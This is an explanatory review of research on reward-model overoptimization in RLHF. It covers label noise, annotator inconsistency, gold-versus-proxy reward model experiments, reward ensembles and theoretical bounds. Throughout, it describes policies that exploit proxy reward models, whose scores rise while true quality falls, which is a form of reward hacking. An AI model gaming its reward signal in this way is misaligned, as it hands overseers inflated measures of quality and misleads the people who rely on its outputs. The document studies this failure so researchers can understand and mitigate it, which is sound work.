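Several recent papers reject the assumption of a fixed flip rate. Xu and colleagues let the probability of a flip depend on the answers' length, how predictable their wording is, and the gap between their rewards. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) makes flips more likely when two preferences are close in strength and calls this more realistic than uniform noise. Both are modeling choices, so they don't establish how people behave.

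*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. This difference is in the expected direction but is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. About a quarter of the strong preferences did not recur, which suggests that people are inconsistent even on pairs that had seemed clear.

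*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also found evidence that when some annotators strongly prefer one answer, another annotator whose judgment was held back is more likely to agree. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with others more often. Human annotators therefore probably make random errors across most pairs and more errors on difficult ones, a pattern that uniform flipping doesn't reproduce.

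### Whether language models disagree where people do

A varied pool of language models might reproduce this pattern without added noise. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three human coders classify texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with one another mostly on the texts that also divided the people. But the coders were applying written definitions, which can confuse people and models alike when they are ambiguous, whereas preferences between chatbot answers depend more on taste.

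For those preferences, the match is much weaker. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models of 8 to 671 billion parameters to predict how much people would disagree about pairs of chatbot answers. The correlation between predicted and actual variance averaged 0.10 to 0.18, depending on the method, and the best result was 0.23. Small models fine-tuned on human labels scored 0.02 or below, so part of the difficulty may be that a handful of labels per pair is too few to measure disagreement well.

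Ni and colleagues also found that asking a model what proportion of people would choose each option captured human disagreement better than sampling its answer repeatedly. Some of the variation in AlpacaFarm's pool comes from sampling, but most comes from differences between GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003. Some of the pool's disagreement may therefore come from the weaker models' mistakes on pairs that people find easy.

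## Experiments in which a reward model plays the human

In AlpacaFarm's ablation, the best-of-$n$ curve eventually declined only when the labels included random flips. Overoptimization doesn't always need noisy labels, however, since other experiments have produced it with labels that contain no random errors.

These experiments use a fixed reward model in place of people. This gold reward model, usually much larger than the proxy reward model, labels the training pairs and later scores the optimized model's answers. Its scores are the true reward by definition.

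### Downturns without label noise

Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-$n$ and PPO without a KL penalty.

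With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted one formula to each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the improvement reverses. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the coefficient of PPO's KL penalty. The best-of-$n$ formula has the same form as the earlier model of label noise, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the height of the peak and the $d$ at which it occurs. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

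Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from results up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

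One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With $n = 10$, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With $n = 100$, it was a confused answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With $n = 30{,}000$, it was an answer about a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. Individual questions don't follow the average curve neatly, and the "true" reward includes any mistakes the gold model makes.

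A proxy trained on noise-free labels can still make large errors on answers unlike those in its training pairs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes an experiment that helps to separate this problem from a simple shortage of labels. The gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, which Dubois and colleagues had trained on human preferences. It labelled answers to 1,000 instructions, with no flipping reported, and the researchers trained proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters on those labels. When they ran PPO against the first proxy, the gold score fell sharply beyond about 200 nats and became negative.

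Wolf and colleagues repeated the process three times. In each round they collected labels on the latest model's answers, trained a new proxy and, in the most reliable version, restarted PPO from the original model. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at high KL divergence even when they trained the proxy only on the newest 1,000 instructions. That proxy had no more labels than the first, so the improvement must have come from labelling answers closer to those that optimization produces. Combining the labels from all four rounds worked even better, but some overoptimization remained.

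Overoptimization can also occur when the gold model is based partly on GPT-4's preferences. In one experiment, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* trained the gold model on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and on 20,000 AlpacaFarm comparisons labelled by GPT-4. The proxy was TinyLlama, a small open model, trained on relabelled AlpacaFarm data. PPO overoptimized this proxy earlier than it had with the larger UltraFeedback dataset. The paper mentions no label flipping in this experiment.

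### Adding noise to the gold model's labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment with AlpacaFarm's human-preference reward model as the gold model. It labelled answers to 46,000 instructions, and the researchers ran the experiment both with these labels and with 25% of them reversed. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers ran best-of-$n$ up to $n = 12{,}500$, which is about 8.4 nats.

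The same flip rate produces less noise with a gold model than in AlpacaFarm, because AlpacaFarm's pool of simulated annotators is inconsistent even before flipping. A gold model always gives the same label to the same pair, so its annotator variance after flipping is only about 0.33, which is closer to the human figure than the noisy pool's 0.43.

Coste and colleagues found it difficult to observe overoptimization in best-of-$n$ without flipping labels, so they used flipped labels when reproducing Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ results. They noted that this agreed with AlpacaFarm's ablation.

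Their appendix indicates, however, that some proxies did overoptimize with unflipped labels. The researchers trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. The proxy with the highest error on held-out pairs did not overoptimize, while others with lower errors did. Chance differences in training can therefore determine whether a downturn appears within the tested range. This result also counts against the hypothesis that proxies with equal held-out error are equally robust to optimization, for which Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence.

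Coste and colleagues then combined the five proxies into an ensemble in three ways. They averaged the scores, used the lowest score so that an answer had to satisfy every proxy, or subtracted a penalty from the average when the proxies disagreed. None of these methods overoptimized in best-of-$n$ with unflipped labels, but averaging did when labels were flipped, while the two more cautious methods did not.

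Averaging probably failed because all five proxies had learned from the same wrong labels. It can cancel errors that differ between proxies, but not errors they share. With noisy labels, the ensembles' final best-of-$n$ scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for single proxies, compared with about 30% higher without flipping.

The proxies disagreed much more at the start with flipped labels than without them. As PPO optimized their average score, disagreement grew by a factor of about 2.5 with flipped labels and almost 3 without them. This suggests that flipping labels made the proxies' judgments less reliable from the start, and that in both cases PPO moved toward answers the proxies had not learned to judge reliably.

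In the PPO experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the score fell late in training only when they flipped 30% of the labels, which fits this account. However, the labels they didn't flip may also have been noisy. Zhang and colleagues mostly trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences collected by Anthropic, and they put its share of noisy labels at 20–30%. They don't say whether the gold model relabelled the data for the PPO experiment.

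The noise already in a dataset can greatly change the effect of adding more. Zhang and colleagues measured proxies' accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, before and after flipping 40% of the training labels. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.4% for proxies trained on HH-RLHF, but from 83.9% to 60.6% for those trained on Skywork-Reward, a more carefully selected dataset.

### How much improvement the labels can support

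Aouad and colleagues approached the problem from another direction, by asking how much true reward any method could gain from a given number of comparisons. They assumed that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

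where $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The two terms inside the minimum are separate limits. The first arises because a divergence of $K$ nats allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ answers, and the best of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average when $n$ is large. The second comes from the labels, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The labels give no information about any other answer, so even a perfect method can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$.

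Label noise makes this upper bound harder to approach but doesn't change it, and Aouad and colleagues proved that gains can still grow at the same rate. In their proof, they compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and rank each answer by the share of comparisons it wins. With more answers, each one is compared more often, so the random errors average out.

The bound implies that improvement will stall, but not that it will reverse. In the proof, the proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given the labels, so optimizing the proxy harder can't lower the expected true reward. Few or noisy labels are therefore not enough to cause a downturn. The proxy must also overrate some answers by more than the labels justify, which a neural network fitted to limited data can easily do.

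To test the predicted growth with $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-$n$ up to $n = 8{,}192$, or about 8 nats. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score reached at any $n$.

They also created more realistic noise than uniform flipping produces. They put the gold scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and drew each label at random with the resulting probability. Pairs with similar scores therefore received the "wrong" label more often than pairs with a clear winner. This changed 33.6% of the labels.

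Without noise, the peak gold score for the smallest proxy closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Adding noise lowered the $R^2$ to 0.951 for that proxy and from 0.989 to 0.963 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy. The researchers didn't test the largest proxy with noisy labels. They suggest that the pattern takes more comparisons to emerge clearly when labels are noisy. Even without noise, the growth is slow, since increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

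These fits describe how the peaks grow with more data. They don't describe the peaks' absolute height or what happens after them. Aouad and colleagues also plot full best-of-$n$ curves for proxies trained on four amounts of data, with and without noise, but they analyze only the peaks. Their study therefore supports the idea that noisy labels remain useful in large numbers, but it doesn't establish how noise affects the timing or size of a downturn.

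### Why AlpacaFarm saw no downturn without flipping

The most plausible way to reconcile these results is that label noise makes the downturn start earlier. If so, AlpacaFarm's noise-free curves would also have fallen eventually, beyond the range that Dubois and colleagues tested.

| Study | Proxy parameters | Training comparisons | Largest $n$ | Best-of-$n$ without added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
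| AlpacaFarm | 7B | 10,000 | 1,024 (5.9 nats) | No decline seen |
| Coste and colleagues | 7M–1.3B | Up to 46,000 | 12,500 (8.4 nats) | Decline hard to observe, but present for some proxies |
| Aouad and colleagues | 0.6B–4B | 600–300,000 | 8,192 (8.0 nats) | Only peaks analyzed |
| Gao and colleagues | 3M–3B | Up to 90,000 | 60,000 (10 nats) | Rises, then falls |

The range matters because a best-of-$n$ curve is nearly flat around its peak. Suppose a noise-free curve follows Gao and colleagues' formula and peaks at $d = 2.5$. It would still be rising at $d = 2.4$, where AlpacaFarm's range ends. It would have lost only 3% of its peak gain by $d = 2.9$, where Coste and colleagues' range ends, and only 7% by $n = 60{,}000$. Such a gentle downturn would be easy to miss, which may be why Coste and colleagues had trouble observing one.

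This explanation works only if flipping moved AlpacaFarm's peak a long way. With human labels, best-of-$n$ did best at about $n = 16$, where $d$ is 1.35. If the noisy pool's curve peaked there too, and if win rates roughly follow the same formula, then $\alpha/\beta$ must have been at least 1.8 times as large without flipping as with it. Otherwise the noise-free peak would have fallen inside the tested range.

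A weaker correlation between the proxy and the true reward wouldn't be enough to explain the overoptimization. The earlier estimate of that effect lowers $\alpha$ by about 21%, which would put the noise-free peak at around $n = 50$. Flipping labels must also have increased $\beta$, presumably by making the proxy's errors worse on unfamiliar answers. Coste and colleagues' proxies disagreed more after flipping, which is consistent with this, although nobody appears to have measured $\beta$ at different flip rates in AlpacaFarm.

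AlpacaFarm's proxy was larger than any of the others in the table, which should delay a downturn, but it was trained on far fewer comparisons than most of them, which should bring one forward. By the earlier estimate, flipping some of the labels left its 10,000 comparisons with about as much information as 1,100 to 2,500 unflipped ones. That is close to the 2,000 or so below which Gao and colleagues' proxies learned very little. This threshold may not apply to a 7-billion-parameter proxy, and AlpacaFarm's noisy proxy had clearly learned something, since optimizing against it improved the win rate at first.

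The choice of evaluator could also have hidden a decline, because a few very bad answers can lower an average score while the win rate still rises. Suppose that further optimization improves 95 answers out of 100 by 0.2 points each and makes the other five worse by 10 points each. The average score falls by 0.31. The win rate can lose at most five percentage points from the bad answers and may gain more than that from the others. GPT-4 was both annotator and evaluator, but that alone can't guarantee a rising curve, because a gold reward model also does both jobs and its scores still fall.

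GPT-4 can detect a decline in some settings. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models directly on human preferences between summaries, without a separate reward model. As they allowed the models to move further from their starting point, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell. Because the preferences came from people, the result doesn't show whether GPT-4 would detect a decline in a model trained on GPT-4's own preferences.
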